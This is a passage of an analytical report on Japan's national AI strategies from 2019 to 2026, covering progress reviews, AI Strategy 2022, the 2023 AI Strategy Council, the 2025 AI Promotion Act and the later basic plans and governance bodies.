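| Data | Techniques to detect bias and errors in shared data | FY2022 | CSTI, MIC, MEXT, METI |
| Digital government | All public services by smartphone, in several languages | FY2025 | MIC |
| Ethics | International framework for the Social Principles | FY2021 | CSTI, the privacy regulator and five ministries |

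The data measures were meant to let the five sectors share what they collected. They included a system for verifying data and identities that the United States and Europe would also recognise. In digital government, the immediate problem was rising costs and staff shortages in rural councils, so MIC was to help them automate office work. Ministries would also hire data and AI specialists and give them authority over the quality of official data.

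The strategy devotes one page to ethics and adopts the three values of the Social Principles. The council set two tasks: to establish the principles in Japan and to build an international framework around them. The second task included preventing "ethics dumping", the practice of moving unethical research to countries with loose rules. None of the measures imposed requirements on companies.

### The reviews of 2020 and 2021

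The 2019 text provided for regular reviews. The first, in June 2020, added manufacturing as a sixth priority sector, partly so that AI could help preserve the know-how of skilled workers before they retired.

The second update, on 11 June 2021, produced AI Strategy 2021. Slides that the Cabinet Office (内閣府) prepared for the ministers, *「ＡＩ戦略2019」の進捗状況及び「ＡＩ戦略2021」への見直し、並びに新ＡＩ戦略の策定について* (2021), show how many measures were on schedule.

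| Area | Measures due in FY2019 on schedule | Measures due in FY2020 on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 of 31 | 58 of 63 |
| Research | 11 of 16 | 33 of 35 |
| Use in the priority sectors | 24 of 26 | 43 of 44 |
| Data infrastructure | 8 of 9 | 9 of 12 |
| Digital government and small firms | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Ethics and other | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| **Total** | **77 of 89 (87%)** | **154 of 171 (90%)** |

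These are high scores, but many of the measures only required a ministry to study something or run a trial. The Promotion Council reported that most of the health measures were still being studied or tested. The infrastructure target was even easier, because it had already been met when ministers adopted the strategy in June 2019. The council noted with satisfaction that 35% of facility managers had adopted new technology, well above the 20% planned for 2020, but the 35% figure dates from March 2019.

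The council acknowledged that people could not yet sufficiently feel the strategy's effects in skills, competitiveness, inclusion or research. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists the strategy as not evaluated.

Japan made progress in education, but the published figures do not measure it against the targets. The government had nearly finished giving every primary and junior high school pupil a computer or tablet. According to the Cabinet Office, subsidies had put educational software into 4,303 schools, and 732 people had taken part in an online programme on solving business problems with AI. By August 2021 the government had certified 78 university and college programmes at literacy level, according to the Cabinet Office's overview of *AI Strategy 2022* (2022). These figures count devices, schools, courses or participants in one scheme, but do not show how many of the 500,000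 graduates a year had learned the basics or how many of the 2,000 experts Japan was producing.

The main addition in 2021 was a new objective, numbered 0 and placed first, on protecting life and property in pandemics and large disasters. 内閣府's *AI戦略2021の大目標と具体目標の一覧* (2022) confirms the 2021 date, though the 2022 strategy developed the objective further. The government added it because Covid-19 had exposed what the council called an unbelievable delay in digitalization, in companies as well as the state, with officials still passing information on paper and nobody sure who owned which data. Ministries were to do what they could within existing programmes and consider new ones from 2022. The council also ordered trial AI training for civil servants and guidelines for ministries on using AI.

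### AI Strategy 2022

The 2021 review was only a stopgap. Officials promised a new strategy by the end of that year, but it did not appear until 22 April 2022. The Government of Japan's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022) contains more argument and far less administrative detail.

Its first half develops objective 0. The government proposed "digital twins", constantly updated computer models of the country's land and infrastructure that could predict earthquake damage and help direct rescue and rebuilding. It wanted to link Japanese data systems with those of suitable partner countries so that companies could keep working if a disaster struck Japan. It also wanted AI to help with climate change and the loss of biodiversity. Economic security appears as a consideration for the first time.

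The government then turned to deployment. It criticised the "baseless optimism" of people who thought that Japan would soon catch up, and asked readers to give up three assumptions. The first was that AI was mainly a replacement for workers, when a system that makes occasional mistakes can still help a person who checks its output. The second was that only engineers could understand AI, when a business could buy it and learn from how others had used it. The third was that a company needed a lot of data to begin, when it could start with a modest service and improve it with data collected from users. The practical goals were more reliable AI, better data, more skilled people, greater use by government, and a focus on fields where Japan was already strong, such as drug discovery and materials.

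The new strategy kept the education headcounts unchanged but dropped the long lists of measures with dates, the names of the responsible ministries, the 6% growth figure and the ten-year horizon. A footnote gives newer productivity data, with Japan at $47.6 an hour in 2019 and the United States at $71.6. These dollar amounts are not comparable with those for 2017 because the price basis is different, but Japan was at about 66% of the American level in both years. In July 2022, 内閣府's *「ＡＩ戦略 2021」の取組状況詳細* (2022) set out how each of the 2021 measures had gone, to help officials work out concrete steps for the new strategy.

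Losing the deadlines matters more than losing the growth figure. The old lists were tedious and some targets were vague, but outsiders could use them to see which ministry was behind schedule.

### Did the strategies do enough for business?

The Japan Association of New Economy complained in 2020 that the original strategy had high ideals and large goals but would not change how companies invested. It wanted a target on the scale of ¥100 trillion for the AI industry. It also asked the government to raise the tax credit for new AI laboratories from 14% to 50% of research costs, and to pass a law allowing wider use of personal data, such as medical scans, where this served the public.

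Since 2019, the government's stated position had been that private companies were the main players and that its own job was to train people, pay for basic research and remove obstacles. It did make some concessions on tax. AI Strategy 2021 reports that companies could now claim the research tax credit for developing software for their own use, and that the government had revised the rates for firms that increased their research spending. The government did not set a ¥100 trillion target. The 2021 text instead cites a forecast of about ¥2 trillion for the Japanese AI market in 2025. The two figures probably cover different things, but the association was clearly asking for much more ambition.

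### Governance and the repeated revisions

Ichikawa found that 2.5% of the sentences in Japan's 2022 strategy were about governance, compared with 65% in an EU white paper, 26% on the American government's AI website and 24% in Britain's strategy.

The closest match to Japan's strategy is the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan that also covers skills, research and data. The EU figure is not a fair comparison because the white paper was largely about how to regulate AI, and the website is not a strategy. Even the UK comparison is imperfect, because Japan had set out most of its thinking on governance in other documents, namely the Social Principles and the guidelines from MIC and METI. The result also depends on what counts as governance, since including all of the 2022 strategy's passages on explainable AI, bias and audits might bring the share to around a tenth.

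That would still be less than half the British figure, so the basic finding stands. The government's priorities also support it, since the July 2022 progress report has 36 pages on education and three on ethics. Ichikawa's explanation is that officials knew the international debate well, but the Japanese public was not very interested in it.

Ichikawa attributes the repeated revisions to thin expertise in government and short staff postings, but this explanation is only partly convincing. The reviews of 2020 and 2021 were planned from the start. The government gave the pandemic, faster movement abroad, and the weak effects of its earlier measures as its reasons for the new strategy of 2022. Outside experts also clearly influenced the text. The advice about improving a service with its users' data draws on a book co-written by Kazuhiro Obara, a member of the Study Council, and a passage on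 vulnerable cities cites an article by the council's chair, Hiroaki Kitano. New advisers with their own ideas can change a strategy as much as staff turnover can. But a ministry with deep expertise of its own would have been better able to keep what was useful in the previous version.

### Language models before ChatGPT

The government stopped paying attention to language models, the systems trained on large amounts of text that ChatGPT later made famous. In 2019 the council had expected slow progress. Its research timetable gave MIC until fiscal 2030 to develop technology that could answer questions from a large body of text, and until 2035 to develop technology that could recognize everyday speech accurately.

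By June 2021, the Promotion Council was describing Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3 as part of a major breakthrough, and noted that GPT-3 could write text that seemed to come from a person. It also recognised the importance of the transformer, the design behind both models, and expected its use to spread from language to images and video. METI's research centre was to expand its large AI computer and work on general models that users could adapt to particular tasks with a few examples. For language, however, the main plan was to improve simultaneous translation in time for the 2025 World Expo in Osaka.

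AI Strategy 2022 mentioned neither GPT nor large language models. It prioritized deep learning and listed language processing and image recognition among the technology's uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later. The strategy's advice that businesses adopt AI built by others suited ChatGPT and similar systems fairly well, but none of the tasks it gave ministries had been written with such systems in mind.

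## What the AI Strategy Council kept and changed

The government set up another advisory body, the AI Strategy Council, barely a year after AI Strategy 2022. ChatGPT had spread quickly in Japan, and people worried about privacy, copyright and false information. In April 2023 the governing Liberal Democratic Party published a white paper calling for a new national AI strategy. Japan also chaired the G7 that year, and Kishida was due to host the other leaders in Hiroshima in the second half of May.

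### From announcement to issues paper

Kishida announced the council on 9 May, at a meeting with six AI executives and specialists in their thirties and forties. According to the news agency Jiji Press, he said much would depend on whether the government could keep pace with the field. The council first met two days later, for 40 minutes. Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the prime minister, went through the main issues, and the eight experts gave their views in turn. Minutes published by the Cabinet Office (内閣府) show that Kishida then gave his instructions to the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials led by Murai. The government moved quickly partly because Kishida, according to Jiji Press, wanted results in time for its economic policy guidelines in June.

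The experts and Murai's team wrote a paper on the issues together and finished it on 26 May, 17 days after the announcement. By then the G7 leaders had met and started the Hiroshima AI Process, in which their ministers were to discuss generative AI and report by the end of the year. The Social Principles had taken almost eleven months from first meeting to adoption, but the experts offered the 2023 paper only as provisional advice, so no council of ministers had to adopt it.

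A government chart headed "new AI study structure" (新たなＡＩの検討体制) includes the Promotion Council, the AI Strategy Council and the AI Strategy Implementation Council. Anzai still chaired the Implementation Council, with Kitano and Shinjo as members. The government had therefore kept the old panel alongside the new one, and Kitano sat on both.

It is unclear what became of the Implementation Council, but it probably just stopped meeting. In the issues paper, the experts wanted policy to centre on their own council and Murai's team, and did not mention Anzai's panel. The government also left it out of its 2025 arrangements.

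### Members and principles carried over

Three of the eight members had sat on the Social Principles Council.

| Member | Position in May 2023 | Earlier cross-government AI panels |
|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo (chair) | Engineering professor, University of Tokyo | Social Principles Council |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief executive, Sony Research | Social Principles Council; AI Strategy Implementation Council; New AI Strategy Study Council |
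| Arisa Ema | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | Social Principles Council |
| Yoshihiro Kawahara | Engineering professor, University of Tokyo | None known |
| Jun Okada | Lawyer, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto | None known |
| Yohei Sadoshima | President of Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists | None known |
| Kunihiro Tanaka | President of Sakura Internet, a cloud company | None known |
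| Shinichi Yamaguchi | Associate professor, International University of Japan | None known |

The new members' work suited the new subject. Sadoshima's clients had copyrights to protect, Tanaka's company rented out computing power, and Yamaguchi studied false information online. As in 2019, no member represented a trade union or a general consumer organisation.

In the issues paper, which the Cabinet Office (内閣府) published, the experts said they were keeping the government's existing strategy and principles (AI Strategy 2022 and the Social Principles) and adding the questions that generative AI had raised. They acknowledged that the Social Principles Council had already discussed plausible lies that destabilise society, fraud using synthetic images and voices, and the gap between people who can use AI and people who cannot. These problems had become more urgent in 2023, as a fake picture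 of an explosion near the Pentagon had just affected American share prices.

The Council also kept soft law, though its experts disagreed about it. At the first meeting, one expert said that a sensible binding rule on serious threats to human rights, security or democracy could help companies by making the law more predictable. Ohya had argued for early legislation in 2018, without success. Another expert wanted soft law wherever possible. In the issues paper, the members said that companies should follow existing laws and guidelines, and that the government should consider new measures where those proved inadequate, without regulating too much. They did not choose between the two experts' positions, which in practice left soft law in place.

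### One set of guidelines for business

The members also called for revising the guidelines that MIC and METI had written for companies. In June 2023, according to Ichikawa, the council instructed the two ministries to merge the guidelines and update them for generative AI. It had no formal power to instruct them, but ministers or deputy ministers from both ministries came to its meetings, which must have made the ministries more likely to comply.

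Officials brought an outline to the fifth meeting, on 8 September. According to the minutes (AI戦略会議, 2023), one member warned against sticking too closely to the old texts. The member said that copying everything over would produce a repetitive patchwork, and that other countries had moved on in the meantime, giving the example of the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Another member wanted separate checklists for companies, local governments and schools. A third wanted manufacturers to record which AI they had built into a product, so that investigators could trace the cause if someone died. A member also asked who would check that companies followed the guidelines, and noted that the Council of Europe, then drafting a treaty on AI, was discussing independent supervisory bodies.

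MIC and METI published the non-binding AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and revised them in March 2025. The guidelines cite the 2019 Social Principles and adopt their three values as a basic philosophy. The ten guiding principles are largely the seven from 2019, with fairness, accountability and transparency split into three separate principles and safety added. The guidelines merged three documents from two ministries into one, but companies still get much the same advice.

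The next version of the AI Guidelines for Business is due in March 2027. MIC's panel began work on it on 30 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). It is to cover robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and to include measures such as giving an agent as few permissions as possible and stopping it when something goes wrong.

### How much was new in 2023

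The clearest change was a list of seven concrete risks, each with a suggested response.

| Risk | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of confidential or personal data | A provider works out users' tastes from their conversations and sells advertising | Companies disclose how they handle data |
| Easier crime | Synthetic voices in telephone fraud | Existing criminal law; software to block harmful answers |
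| Disinformation | Fake images and accounts that sway elections | Existing law on defamation and obstruction of business; tools to detect fakes |
| Cyberattacks | Attack e-mails that filters miss | Government collects and publicises cases |
| Harm to education | Pupils use AI for their homework | MEXT guidelines, planned before the summer |
| Copyright infringement | Output that resembles an existing work | Explain current law; experts study the open questions |
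| Unemployment | Less work for writers and illustrators | Follow the research; retraining |

This is much more specific than anything in the Social Principles. The responses are cautious, though, and mostly start from existing laws. The members also saw failing to use AI as a risk. They feared that Japan's trade deficit in digital services, by some accounts ¥4 trillion, would grow, and that foreign suppliers might cut Japan off.

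Ichikawa sees the attention to risk as the main difference from the earlier strategies. That is true of the issues paper, but at the first meeting the experts talked at least as much about industry. One wanted Japan to build a language model at least as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), arguing in part that people who had never built one would write bad safety rules. Another expected the deficit in cloud services alone to approach ¥10 trillion by 2030, and warned that further digitalisation would therefore make Japan poorer. Kitano and Matsuo had made similar complaints in 2018.

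The council also focused on generative AI, but some members resisted this. One called the term a buzzword and said that many of the problems under discussion were older than the technology or had little to do with AI. In September, another member warned against writing the guidelines too narrowly around generative AI, since a different breakthrough might come in two or three years.

The members thought computing power and data were the most important things the government could provide to support AI development. Japan had far too little computing power to meet demand, and electricity would be the next shortage. They wanted national research institutes to take the lead in assembling Japanese-language data. Earlier strategies had also paid for computers and data systems, so the changes were mainly in priority and funding. By September 2023 the ministries had requested more than ¥160 billion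 for AI in the next budget, 40% more than the year before. METI had already chosen a private developer, Preferred Networks, to use the large AI computer at the ministry's research institute.

The prime minister attended some of the council's meetings, which set it apart from the earlier expert panels. Kishida was at the first meeting, but the minutes of the fifth do not list him. His successor, Shigeru Ishiba, spoke at a meeting in December 2024 and at the fourteenth meeting, on 2 June 2025. The regular attendance of ministers or their deputies probably mattered more. The ministries had sent officials instead to Kitano's Study Council in 2021.

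The meetings were short. The first and fifth lasted 40 minutes, and the fourteenth lasted 30, according to AI戦略会議's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). In a 40-minute meeting, eight experts would have at most five minutes each, even if no minister spoke. This was closer to the Promotion Council's practice than to that of a working panel, and most of the real discussion must have taken place between meetings, with Murai's team. As with Kitano's Study Council, the experts who made each remark are not named in the minutes.

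The council met unusually often only at the beginning, holding five meetings in its first four months and nine in the next 21. By comparison, the panel on social principles met eight times in about seven months in 2018.

Kishida wanted the council's work to go into the yearly innovation strategy, the economic guidelines and international rules. The link with the innovation strategy dated from 2019, but AI now took up only part of that document, and AI Strategy 2022 had no successor. At the fourteenth meeting Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, described the AI part of the 2025 edition as groundwork for a later basic plan. The new national strategy that the ruling party had wanted in April 2023 did not arrive until December 2025.

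### The 2025 Act and the bodies under it

In February 2024 a team of Liberal Democratic Party politicians outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify the government and report to it. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025, is much milder. It sets out general responsibilities, creates new bodies and contains no penalties. When AI infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and give companies guidance or advice. The act came fully into force on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府).

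One member of the AI Strategy Council thought the lack of penalties could be an advantage. Authorities with strong powers often hesitate to use them in unclear cases, so officials with weaker powers might raise problems sooner. This is plausible for companies that care what the government thinks of them, but not for malicious users.

The Act put the prime minister in charge of a new AI Strategic Headquarters (人工知能戦略本部), with all the other ministers as members. Its membership is almost the same as the Promotion Council's, but it was established by statute and has a more powerful chair.

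| | From 2018 | From May 2023 | From September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Promotion Council, under the Chief Cabinet Secretary | Promotion Council | AI Strategic Headquarters, under the prime minister |
| Experts | AI Strategy Expert Meeting, under Anzai | AI Strategy Council, under Matsuo, alongside Anzai's panel | New expert panel, under Matsuo |
| Officials | Team under a special adviser to the prime minister | AI Strategy Team, under a special adviser to the prime minister | AI Strategy Promotion Meeting, under the minister for AI |

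The officials' body (人工知能戦略推進会議) is separate from the Promotion Council, despite their similar names. Its founding decision, from the Cabinet Office (内閣府), gives seats to nearly every ministry and agency, including the casino regulator. The Finance Ministry sends its official for cybersecurity and information systems. In 2018 it had sent a deputy head of the Budget Bureau, so the new body has a weaker link to the officials who control the budget.

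The new expert panel (人工知能戦略専門調査会) first met on 19 September 2025. Its 16 members included all eight members of the 2023 council, and they elected Matsuo as chair. Five members had sat on the Social Principles Council, including Matsuo, Kitano, Ema and the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes again name the speaker of each remark. Masaya Mori, an executive at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, asked for policies on work and education that followed the 2019 principles.

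### Do the 2019 principles still count?

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reports that it adopted the second on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) set out three policy principles in its December 2025 draft. The first was to combine innovation with risk management in order to realise the ideas in the Social Principles. Its July 2026 draft keeps this wording.

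The second draft also includes a promise to reconsider the Social Principles now that society is reorganising itself around AI. Kitano, who had been vice-chair of the council that wrote them, had gone further at the expert panel's meeting on 26 June 2026. According to Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, he said it was time to move from "Human-Centric AI" to an "AI-Centric Society", and to design institutions on the assumption that AI would replace people in more and more work. Yamaguchi was more cautious. He pointed out that many people still wanted a human to decide in court, in medicine and in personnel matters, and he warned against trusting AI's judgments too much. This dispute is partly an old one, since the council of 2019 had avoided requiring human intervention.

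The Social Principles probably have at least an indirect influence on the government's guidelines under the Act, which the Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025. When the expert panel discussed the guidelines that September, members wanted them to build on the Hiroshima AI Process and on existing Japanese guidelines, which the Social Principles had shaped.

The basic plans partly return to the format of AI Strategy 2019. The government again names the ministries responsible for each measure, a practice it had dropped in 2022, but it gives hardly any deadlines. It also intends to revise the plan every year for the time being. Ichikawa had treated repeated revision as a symptom of weak expertise.

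The Promotion Council has no visible role in any of this. Under the first plan, the Headquarters, the officials' meeting and the expert panel are responsible for delivery, and the council appears only as the body that adopted the Social Principles. It may still discuss AI as part of general innovation policy.

The Chief Cabinet Secretary, however, has returned as a chair, alongside the minister for AI and digital reform, of the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council (AI・デジタル改革推進会議), which the Cabinet created on 20 October 2026. It replaced a digital reform council from 2023, according to 日本時事新聞. According to the prime minister's office, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara used the first meeting, on 22 October, to ask for a description by the end of the year of how people should use AI in government, industry and daily life in 2030. He also asked for a review of the AI Promotion Act.

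The expert panel took up both subjects on 26 October, with working groups on amending the Act and on indicators of progress. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) put generative AI adoption at 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport. Both sectors had been priorities since 2019.
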